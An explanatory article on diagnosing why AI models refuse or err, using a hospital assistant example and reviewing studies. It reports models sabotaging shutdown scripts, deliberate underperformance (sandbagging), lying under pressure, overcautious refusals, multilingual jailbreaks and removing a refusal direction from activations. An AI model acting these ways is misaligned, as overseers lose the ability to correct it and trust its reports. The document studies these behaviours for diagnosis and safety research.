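| Policy | The model's rules, guidelines or programming | 6.0% |
| Capacity | Missing tools, access, knowledge or abilities | 0.8% |

Two of the researchers independently coded a sample containing 77 refusals and agreed on the reason for every one. GPT-5.5, which coded the full set, matched their labels on 72 of the 77. Coders can therefore classify stated reasons quite reliably with broad categories and a rule for breaking ties. But the rule only selects one of the reasons in the text, which may not be the one that mattered most, so the overlap that caused problems in the earlier study remains.

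Models differ widely in how often they explain their refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, compared with 9% for GPT-5.3 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. If a hospital replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.3, its monitor could show a surge in ethical refusals even if the assistant were declining the same requests.

An operator who knows which model wrote an unexplained refusal still can't be sure whether it came from safety training or from a failure to cope with the task. Llama-3.1-8B declined more than 90% of the harmful requests, and 77% of those refusals gave no reason. But *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* attributed similar replies from this model to its limited ability.

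The shares in the table leave out 58 responses that the providers' filters blocked. These made up 9.5% of the responses from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues could set them aside because the provider returned an empty response or a safety flag. In a product that showed an apology instead, these blocks would look like the model's own refusals.

Every request in the study was harmful, so policy was the likely cause of almost every refusal. The low figure for capacity is therefore more useful as a rough estimate of how often models claim inability when they are following a policy. It doesn't show that inability rarely causes refusals. In one of the examples used to instruct GPT-5.5, an older model, Zephyr-7B-beta, declined to write malicious software, claiming it was "not capable of writing code", and then outlined how an attacker might build the program.

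Harmful answers can contain clues too. Models sometimes state a refusal and then do what the user asked, so Li and colleagues ignored stated refusals and judged whether each response delivered the requested content. If the assistant tells the poisoner that it can't help with hurting anyone and then lists the amounts, the fault is probably unrefused harm, because the answer mentions the danger. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence of unrecognised harm, since a model may represent the danger without mentioning it.

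### Knowing when to refuse and knowing why

A model can also misidentify its own reason for refusing. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in systems that answer from supplied documents, as a hospital assistant might answer from a drug reference. The researchers built two test sets, one with a single document per question and one with several, each starting from 100 questions that leading models could answer well. They then altered the questions or documents to introduce one of six defects, such as a missing fact, two contradictory facts or an ambiguous term.

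Mild alterations left the question answerable, while stronger ones required a refusal. The model had to either answer or return a code naming the defect. The leading models could answer the original questions, so their failures on the altered versions came from the alterations rather than the difficulty of the subject.

A refusal counted as correct only if it named the right defect. Claude-4-Sonnet had the best refusal score on the single-document set, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on the multi-document set, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%.

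These scores combine two skills, detecting when to refuse and identifying the reason, and a model may have one without the other. On the single-document set, GPT-4o refused so readily that it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. When it had to name the defect, it was right 54.1% of the time. Models in general overused "missing information", which made up a quarter of all responses on this set and was often given when the actual defect was ambiguity or a mismatch in the level of detail.

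Suppose the hospital's drug reference gives two conflicting doses of gentamicin and the assistant replies that the information is missing. The pharmacy might add a third document, which would leave the contradiction in place. If the reference is clear and the assistant is overcautious, the same reply would lead the pharmacy to look for a gap that doesn't exist.

All six defects are reasons a model cannot answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a monitor can separate inability from policy. Its results do suggest that training can make the two harder to separate. In OLMo models of every size tested, further training on preferred and rejected answers made refusals more accurate, by a factor of 3.4 in the largest case. Developers use similar training to teach safety refusals. An update meant to make a model safer could therefore also change how often it claims to lack information, though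 Muhamed and colleagues did not test that.

The defects are artificial, and real documents have flaws that are harder to imitate. In a human check of 180 altered questions from each set, 93.1% of the single-document questions and 88.3% of the multi-document ones were judged sound. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### Harmful answers and irrelevant ones

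Some failures involve neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. For example, the model may misunderstand the request and write about something else. Von Recum and colleagues excluded these answers from their taxonomy because the model hadn't declined anything, but researchers studying languages with little training text count them because they are common in those languages.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) measured how often models produced harmful responses to malicious requests and, separately, how often they followed the instruction at all. In less-resourced languages, GPT-4 gave harmful responses more often and relevant responses less often, about 80% of the time compared with almost 100% in well-resourced languages. An irrelevant answer suggests that the model didn't understand the request, while a harmful one suggests that it understood well enough to help and that safety training didn't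 stop it.

A monitor that counts only harmful answers can mistake poor comprehension for safety. Suppose the hospital sends its assistant 1,000 harmful requests in English and the same 1,000 in a local language, with these results:

| | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals | 950 | 750 |
| Irrelevant answers | 0 | 200 |
| Harmful share of all answers | 5% | 5% |
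| Harmful share of relevant answers | 5% | 6.25% |

Among the requests it seems to have understood, the assistant complies more often in the local language, although it looks equally safe in both languages overall. If a later version understands every request and still complies at that rate, harmful answers will rise to 6.25% without any change in how well the safety training works.

More recent results suggest that comprehension has become the larger part of the problem. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared English with four less-resourced languages, and researchers read every response and labelled it safe, harmful or unrelated. With single requests, harmful responses were uncommon overall. The language affected how often models gave unrelated responses, but it had no statistically significant effect on how often they gave harmful ones (p = 0.089).

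That result is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that a modest effect on harm remains plausible. The test also grouped irrelevant responses with safe ones. As the table shows, this can hide weaker safety when a model misunderstands prompts, so it would be better to also compare harmful responses with refusals alone.

Averaging results across languages can hide opposite faults. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in 12 Indic languages and found that safety judgements agreed across languages in only 12.8% of cases. Some models refused harmless requests in less-resourced scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe text. Retraining every model to be stricter would reduce the second fault but worsen the first.

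The monitor's own judge may also be less accurate in these languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test of two models in 10 languages in which people checked the AI judge's labels. The test measured how often the judge and the people disagreed and how often the models refused. A hospital would need a similar check for each language its staff use, because a judge that misreads a language could mistake an irrelevant answer for a safe one.

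### Claiming inability on one topic only

Comparing answers across topics, like comparing them across languages, can show where a failure is concentrated. If an assistant says it can't do a task on one topic but does the same task easily on another, a general lack of skill is unlikely to be the cause.

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, reports a case of this kind, based on one 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The model readily analysed other companies and the market for recruitment start-ups. When Lee asked it to judge its own provider, it repeatedly replied that it had no internal documents or no basis for a judgement. When challenged about the difference, it agreed that this was "an obvious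 inconsistency" from an outsider's point of view.

Lee calls the pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated bad experiences they could not control. The model's market analyses are evidence against one rival explanation, that it couldn't reason about companies, and weaker evidence against another, that it lacked information. It presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either, which favours Lee's reading, but the tasks weren't closely matched. Public facts may be enough to assess a start-up's prospects but not to show whether a provider trained its model to promote paid services.

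Lee also acknowledges that the pattern could come from legitimate safety concerns, legal caution or a side effect of training, and justifiably makes no claim about its cause. Lee chose the material because it showed selective refusal and pressed the model hard on its contradictions, so the study can't show how common the behaviour is. Refusals became more frequent later in the conversation, but so did questions about sensitive topics. Lee also fits a mathematical model in which refusal depends on the gap between "alignment pressure" and competence, but estimates that gap from the same labels the model is meant to explain, so the fit provides no independent test.

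The model's own explanations don't settle the matter. At one point it denied that any rule forbade the judgement. Later, when Lee recast it as a fictional system, it described a rule tailored to suppress answers about its provider. It gave both accounts in response to leading questions, and there is no reason to trust the second more. Even if the selective refusal is real, it could come from safety training, the provider's instructions or a filter.

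The comparison is still useful, and an operator can make it with ordinary traffic and better-matched tasks. Suppose the hospital's assistant multiplies a patient's weight by a dose per kilogram for antibiotics, but claims it can't do calculations when the drug is an opioid. The arithmetic is the same, so the claim is almost certainly false, and the operator should look for a rule about opioids. A claim that it doesn't know the opioid dose would be harder to dismiss, because knowing one drug's dose doesn't imply knowing another's.

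### When the stated reason isn't the operative one

Refusals are unreliable evidence mainly because the stated reason may not be the actual cause. A model can claim inability when it is following a policy, as Zephyr-7B-beta seems to have done, or report missing information when the information is there. It can also have two reasons, either of which would be enough for it to refuse, and mention only one. A filter's message is even less informative because the operator wrote it in advance and it stays the same whatever triggered the filter.

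How much this weakens the evidence depends on how often policy refusals claim inability. Suppose 900 of the hospital's last 1,000 refusals came from policy and 100 from real inability, and the assistant admitted inability in 80 of those 100. If 1% of the policy refusals also claimed inability, roughly the rate Li and colleagues found for harmful requests, that would add 9 false claims. About 90% of the claims would then be true, and the operator could reasonably act on them. If the rate were 20%, there would be 180 false claims, and only 31% of all the claims would be true.

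The nurse's questions are legitimate, so the rate for harmful requests may not apply to them. The rate could also be much higher on particular topics, as it may have been in Lee's conversation. Reading more refusals won't reveal the rate, because their text contains only the stated reason. The operator has to establish the real cause for a sample of refusals another way, such as by repeating the requests with the safety instructions changed or checking whether the two kinds of refusal differ inside the model.

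## Asking the system again under changed conditions

Suppose the assistant refuses the nurse's question about gentamicin and mentions only patient safety. The operator removes the instruction not to prescribe, sends the question again and gets a correct dose. The operator now knows two things the refusal didn't show: the instruction contributed to the refusal, and the model could produce the dose. Two faults that produce the same answer at first may produce different answers when the conditions change, so the second request can distinguish them.

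The comparison works only if nothing else differs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. The operator therefore has to measure how much the answers vary under unchanged conditions before attributing a difference to the change.

### Repeating the same request

Scattered errors suggest that the system is unreliable at a task, while the same error every time suggests a stable cause. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement by splitting a model's error on a question into two parts:

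error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual answers spread around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance, which the paper calls error-incoherence, runs from 0, when the errors are all consistent, to 1, when they are all inconsistent.

The researchers calculated the split in three ways and got similar patterns. The easiest to do by hand uses the Brier score, which assigns 1 to the chosen option and 0 to every other option, then adds up the squared differences from the correct answer. The table shows this calculation for four patterns of answers the assistant might give when asked the same dosing question many times.

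| Answers to the dosing question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong dose | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |
| Right 20% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong dose | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| Never right, ten wrong doses equally often | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 45% |
| Never right, always the same wrong dose | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

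An assistant that is right 80% of the time can do the task, so the operator should suspect an occasional slip or an intermittent serving defect. An assistant that gives ten different wrong doses is probably guessing, while one that always gives the same wrong dose may have learned a false fact or be reading a misprint in the drug reference. Guessing and a learned falsehood are both skill gaps, but their incoherence scores differ a lot, so the operator should read the answers rather than rely on the score alone.

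Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice science and general knowledge, software repairs graded by unit tests, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent.

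As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. A hospital can therefore reduce scattered errors by asking several times and combining the answers, but a stable error needs a different repair.

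Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. In the table, too, the most accurate assistant has the highest incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the original experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence combines problems with different causes and fixes.

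For a monitor, the objection about the broken model matters most. A consistent error shows a stable cause, but most stable causes in the hospital have nothing to do with intent. A filter that checks only the request will usually give the same result every time. Safety training that rewarded too much caution would also produce a consistent refusal, even though nobody intended it and the model isn't pursuing it as a goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a badly specified training objective could dominate the error, but they believe their own tasks were largely free of that problem.

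Repeating a request can also mislead in simpler ways. Even after thirty identical wrong answers, the system might still give a different answer up to about 10% of the time. If the service stores and reuses its answers, the repeats aren't independent. A faulty server may also recover before the operator replays the request, so a defect that affected every patient for an hour can look like a single random error.

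### Making the instructions clearer

Sometimes a system misbehaves because its instructions conflict. The hospital may have told its assistant to answer staff questions fully and also never to prescribe, without saying which rule applies when a nurse asks what dose to give. The operator can test for this by rewriting the instructions to say which rule takes priority. This test was central to a dispute about whether AI models resist being shut down.

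*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, July 2025) describes experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would be shut down, and it had enough access to disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

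Commenters objected that the models had been given incompatible orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Schlatter and colleagues responded with four more explicit prompts, the strongest of which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. One model, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of tests despite instructions to allow it with the task unfinished. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize over user messages, made models sabotage shutdown more often.

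Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each condition 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action triggered the shutdown.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
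| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. The test with no conflict is especially informative because it kept the original, unclarified instructions and moved the shutdown to the end. If the models' strongest drive had been to keep running, they should have resisted shutdown even after finishing the maths. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though its results don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

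In many of the 93% of runs where Gemini didn't comply, it tried to submit its answers early or save its work rather than sabotage the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its rates aren't comparable with Google DeepMind's. This difference may be why Gemini complied perfectly with Palisade's instruction but only 84% of the time with Google DeepMind's. The clarified prompt set the priority, and it also told Gemini to keep requesting the next task, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by stopping altogether. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that second change.

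Palisade published follow-up experiments while Google DeepMind was still preparing its post, and clearer prompts again reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well. The two groups' findings are closer than the dispute suggests. Schlatter and colleagues had already reported that models often explained their sabotage as a way to finish the task. They had also found that resistance rose substantially in every model they tested when a prompt said "you will never run again", but had called this evidence for a survival motive hard to interpret. The threat of replacement had no such effect in Google DeepMind's test, where the priority was clear. Such threats may matter only when the instructions leave the model a choice.

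People still disagree about what it proves when clearer instructions stop a model from resisting shutdown. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that a model may work out that avoiding shutdown helps with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order. Clear instructions would then override the tendency without showing that ambiguity had caused it. A member of the team answered that following the user's goal under unclear instructions is enough to explain these results, so the experiment adds no evidence of a more general drive. That seems right about this experiment, but the tendency could still return in another setting, and BlueDot's one-week replication, *Shutdown resistance revisited*, doesn't settle whether it will. Resistance was also never universal, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) says that most of Palisade's results for twelve of its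 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The same caution applies to the hospital case. If the system gives the nurse the dose after the operator adds "quoting the drug reference is not prescribing", the operator has found a repair but not necessarily the cause. The new sentence may have resolved a conflict, or it may have outweighed overcautious safety training that will still cause refusals elsewhere. Someone who tries enough wordings will also find one that works by luck. A reader of Palisade's post rewrote the prompt until four model settings each avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs, but warned against relying on the results for the two models used to refine it. A new wording needs testing on questions that weren't used to write it.

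Another weakness of artificial tests is that the model may treat them as puzzles. Without a prior warning, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. With a warning, there were fewer failures, but Gemini considered this in 89% of them. An operator can reduce the problem by replaying real requests.

### Giving a deliberately wrong instruction

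Clarifying a prompt also makes it longer, and any extra text about refusing might change how often a model refuses. To check for this, the operator can add an instruction of similar length that should make no difference.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, on models that take images as well as text. They took 900 harmless questions from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying image, for instance because the question rests on a false premise. They then added one of three instructions. The first was to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence, and the second was to refuse anything that "should not be answered". The third, the control, was to refuse dangerous requests and answer safe ones normally.

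The table gives the share of questions each model refused with no added instruction, followed by the change in percentage points when the instruction came before or after the question.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence instruction | General instruction | Safety instruction (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | +27.0 / +19.4 | +41.4 / +33.1 | +13.2 / +10.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | +38.9 / +30.8 | +30.9 / +18.4 | +6.3 / +0.2 |
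| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | +30.3 / +45.2 | +21.6 / +27.3 | −1.6 / −2.3 |

The evidence and general instructions had a larger effect than the control in every model, so the content of an instruction matters. But the control also nearly doubled refusals in InternVL3-2B, the smallest model, even though it told the model to answer every question. Without the control, an operator might have attributed the whole 27-point rise under the evidence instruction to better recognition of missing evidence.

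With the safety instruction placed first, InternVL3-2B refused 119 more questions than before. The researchers' AI judge found a safety reason in only 12 of them. Refusals that cited missing evidence rose by 67, and those that gave no clear reason rose by 40. A monitor that read only the text of the refusals would have attributed most of the increase to the images, although the safety instruction caused it.

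Many individual answers also changed even when the overall refusal rate barely moved. Placing the safety instruction before the question lowered Qwen's refusal rate by 1.6 points, but 21.8% of its responses changed category. Some questions went from answered to refused, and slightly more went the other way. When an instruction was moved from before the question to after it, 14% to 24% of items switched from answer to refusal or back. If a system samples its answers at random, some will switch even when the request stays the same, so the unchanged request has to be repeated first.

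### Testing the same skill where nothing is at stake

A matched task is a harmless task that needs the same skill as the original, and it is useful only if the match is close. Giving a newborn's dose requires knowledge of the drug and arithmetic, so the hospital needs at least two matched tasks. One can test arithmetic by giving the assistant an invented drug dosed at 5 mg per kilogram and asking for the dose for a 3 kg animal. If the assistant answers 15 mg, it can do this arithmetic. Another can test knowledge by presenting the gentamicin question as a pharmacy exam question. If the assistant passes the exam version but refuses the nurse, it has the knowledge, and the operator should look at the safety layer.

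If the system gave a nurse the wrong dose, passing an exam version of the question is weaker evidence that the safety layer caused the error. Exam questions and their answers are common in training data, so a model may recite an answer that it can't apply to a real patient. If the matched task is easier than the original, a capability failure can look like a safety-layer failure.

A control used by Suresh and colleagues had the same problem. They trained versions of their models to refuse unanswerable questions, and two of the training methods raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%. To check whether the models now refused everything, they asked each one to explain what was in 176 images, and none refused. This rules out blanket refusal, but the models may still have refused many answerable questions that resembled the ones they were trained on, because describing a picture is much easier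 than answering a specific question about it.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply the matched-task idea to false statements in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argue that many tests of honesty really measure accuracy, because checking whether a statement is true doesn't show whether a model that says something false is mistaken or is contradicting what it believes. MASK therefore uses one prompt to elicit the model's belief and another to give it a reason to say otherwise. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as dishonest even if it is true, while a false statement that matches the belief counts as inaccurate.

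*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 hand-written examples in six categories. Some test widely known facts, while others prompt the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or defend an earlier false claim. One category omits the belief question because the prompt already supplies the facts.

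Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models that did well on existing truthfulness tests still lied under pressure. The models date from early 2025 or before, but distinguishing accuracy from honesty still helps operators choose a fix. Suppose the hospital instructs its assistant to reassure patients, and the assistant tells one of them that a sedative is safe with alcohol. The operator can ask about the combination again without that instruction. If the assistant now warns against it, the operator should rewrite the instruction.

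The method works only if the model has a stable belief to contradict. If the assistant calls the combination safe half the time when asked the neutral question, a false statement under pressure may be another guess. The operator should therefore repeat the neutral question before treating any contradiction as a lie.

### Recovering the missing performance

A model can fail a task, and every matched version of it, even though it has the skill. The prompt may not draw the skill out, or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Elicitation means prompting or training a model to perform as well as it can. If elicitation greatly improves the model's performance, the model probably already had the skill.

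*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested how well this works for catching sandbagging. A red team prepared sets of five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that were harmless. A blue team had to say which were which. It had no information about how the models were made, but could compare them with a weak model it knew to be harmless. The teams played a trial game with simple models, then a two-phase final game with harder ones.

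| Game | Time allowed | New methods allowed | Sandbaggers caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 40 person-hours | Reading outputs, prompting | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, first phase | 160 person-hours | Probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, second phase | 80 person-hours | Further training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase of the final game, the blue team was confident that only one of the five models was fit to deploy, and that model was a sandbagger. Training then exposed it, but meanwhile the team lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, which underperformed on only one kind of task.

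These numbers are too small to give reliable rates. Two false alarms among three harmless models are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The reasons for the false alarms are more informative. One of the wrongly flagged models was a copy of the weak comparison model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size, so it mistook errors caused by a real lack of skill for signs that the model was hiding its ability. A hospital that has paid for a large model could easily make the same mistake.

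Prompting was a poor way to tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, as well as worked examples, looking for surprising improvements. But harmless models sometimes improved as much as sandbaggers, even in response to unrelated text such as Bible verses, and different models responded to different prompts. An 8-point improvement helped the team identify one sandbagger, but this was the only success, and there were many false alarms.

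Training on one correct demonstration of a task worked much better. It restored full performance in both sandbaggers on the tasks they had been sandbagging, although the researchers confirmed this for one only after the game, because the blue team ran out of time. That model gained about 35 points, although sandbagging had lowered its score by only 13. Harmless models improved too. One gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science, and the comparison model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% by copying the demonstrated moves, because the opponent always played the same way.

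Improvements don't show that a model was hiding anything, and their size doesn't show how much it was hiding. Training on a different task improved the model that underperformed broadly but not the one that underperformed narrowly, and it also improved the harmless comparison model. Training the models to stop refusing raised no model's score and lowered most of them. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to prove it. They add that models that underperform for their own reasons may resist elicitation more than the models in the study did.

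For ordinary faults, the operator rarely needs to know whether the model was holding back on purpose. If one worked example raises the assistant's accuracy on newborn doses from 60% to 90%, the hospital can put the example in the system instructions and postpone buying a stronger model. The hospital has to measure that accuracy on drugs the example doesn't mention, since otherwise the assistant may be copying, as the models did at noughts and crosses.

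### Running the tests in the hospital

When the monitor flags a wrong dose or a refusal, the operator should start with the tests that take the least effort. The first should be to repeat the same query, because every later comparison depends on knowing how much the answers vary.

| Order | What the operator sends | Requests | Result that narrows the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repetition | The unchanged request, 30 times | 30 | Mostly correct answers suggest a slip or a serving defect |
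| 2. Matched tasks | Five harmless tasks with the same skill, 30 times each | 150 | Repeated failures suggest a skill gap |
| 3. Instructions | The request with a clarified instruction and with an irrelevant one, 30 times each | 60 | Only the clarified version succeeds, which suggests conflicting instructions |
| 4. Elicitation | Similar questions with and without a worked example, then training if necessary | 100 or more | A large improvement on new questions suggests unused ability |

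For a refusal, it makes sense to try changing the instructions before running the matched tasks, since instructions are easier to test and repair. If the assistant passes the matched tasks but still refuses under every version of the instructions, the remaining suspects are safety training and the filter. Changing the request alone may not show which of the two is responsible. The operator can replay the request with the filter switched off, provided the system allows it and nobody outside the test sees the answer.

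The first three tests need 240 requests per case. If the hospital handles 100,000 requests a month and the monitor flags 1% of them, testing every flagged case would take 240,000 requests, more than twice the normal traffic. Testing 50 of them at random would take 12,000, or 12% of traffic, and would still show which causes are common. Stopping as soon as one result is clear reduces the number of requests further.

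Thirty repeats are enough to detect only large effects. When an assistant refuses about half the time, the refusal rates under two instructions have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes nearly 800 requests under each instruction. For small effects, spreading the requests over many different questions, as Suresh and colleagues did, is better because repeated answers to one question are weak evidence about the others.

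None of these requests should go through the live service. A nurse who received an answer produced under loosened instructions would be taking part in an experiment without knowing it. The operator needs a separate copy of the system with the same model version, instructions, drug reference and filter, along with permission to reuse requests that may contain patient details. If the assistant can act, for instance by ordering drugs, the copy also needs simulated tools, because nobody can undo a real order and repeat it. Elicitation by training requires staff time and either access to the model's weights or a training service from the supplier. The blue team couldn't finish in 80 person-hours, or 16 per model.

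If the poisoner got an answer, the operator also needs to know whether the model recognised the danger. The closest behavioural test, which resembles MASK, is to ask the model in a separate conversation how dangerous the request is. *ManagerBench* similarly had models rate harm apart from their decisions. A model that rates the request as harmless has probably failed to recognise the harm. If it rates the request as dangerous, unrefused harm is more likely, but the direct question may have prompted the model to consider a danger that it missed while answering the poisoner.

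## Measurements inside the model

Someone who can read a model's internal calculations can look there for signs that the model detected danger as it processed the poisoner's request, instead of asking the model whether the request is dangerous.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much, but texts with something in common tend to have similar lists.

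A direction is a list of the same length that describes how activations shift when one property of the text changes. To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones. If activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2), the direction would be (4, 0), and only the first number would carry information about harm. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways, and close to 0 for two random lists of thousands of numbers.

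A probe uses activations to classify a text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

A probe finds only a correlation, so researchers also change the activations and watch what the model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) did this with a direction for refusal. Removing it from the activations largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction affects whether a model refuses, but this experiment doesn't show whether it is also involved when a model refuses because it can't do the task.

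### Refusals from ignorance and refusals from policy

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal directly. They built 213 sets of four prompts, matched in topic and wording. One example concerns requests for a phone number.

| Prompt | Whose number the user wants | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
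| Knowledge refusal | A character in a novel | Refuse, because no such number exists |
| Knowledge control | The Library of Congress | Answer |
| Safety refusal | A named resident of the user's building | Refuse, because the number is private |
| Safety control | The building's management office | Answer |

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its original form and in a version with extra training in both kinds of refusal. They kept a set only if all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. For each kind of refusal and each layer, they calculated

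d = average of (h_refusal − h_control)

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Subtracting the matched control removes much of the effect of topic and wording.

The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, at a layer a quarter to halfway through the model. Son and colleagues also split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a separate part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow arithmetically from the cosines, so they aren't additional evidence.

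Next, the researchers trained probes to separate one kind of refusal from its controls and tested those probes on the other kind. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models, where guessing would score 50%.

| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals | 80–86% | 82–86% |

The probes trained on safety refusals worked about as well on knowledge refusals, so they seem to detect refusal in general. Suppose the hospital's supplier uses such a probe to count policy refusals. If the probe is 85% accurate and errs equally often on refusals and controls, it will also flag 85 of every 100 knowledge refusals. The supplier would then mistake these for policy refusals and loosen the safety training of a model that doesn't know the doses.

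A probe trained on knowledge refusals might be more selective, but its low accuracy on safety refusals doesn't show whether it is. The probe could be flagging neither safety refusals nor their controls, which is what the supplier wants, or it could be flagging many of both.

Son and colleagues trained a probe to tell the two kinds of refusal apart. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random example of one kind a higher score than a random example of the other, was only about 0.61, where chance is 0.5. A probe for refusal of either kind had an AUC of about 0.95.

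The grounds for knowledge refusals and safety refusals became distinct only near the end of the model. The researchers measured how far each kind of refusal moved, at every layer, along the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that safety refusals don't share. Both stayed near zero through most of the model and moved apart in the last few layers. When they translated the final-layer directions into words, the part shared by both directions favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". They conclude that the commitment to refuse forms in a model before the specific reason does.

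The split may be less sudden than it looks, because activations usually grow from layer to layer and this measure doesn't correct for that. It is also a split between averages, so individual refusals can still overlap, which would explain why the direct probe did poorly.

The main results held for two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the pattern also appeared in a separate set of 125 matched examples. But the prompts are clear-cut cases that every model handled correctly. Many of the knowledge refusals concern things that don't exist or that nobody could verify, and recognising a fictional person is different from not knowing the dose of a real drug. A model that lacks a skill also often gives a confident wrong answer, which a refusal probe can't detect.

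*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals of unsupported, incomplete and unsafe requests. It found less overlap than Son and colleagues did, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Its prompts came from several datasets and weren't matched as closely, so differences in topic may account for part of the gap. Son and colleagues also reported results from the layer with the highest agreement. Both studies found a large shared component, and in both, adding different refusal directions made models refuse more often while changing the reasons they gave.

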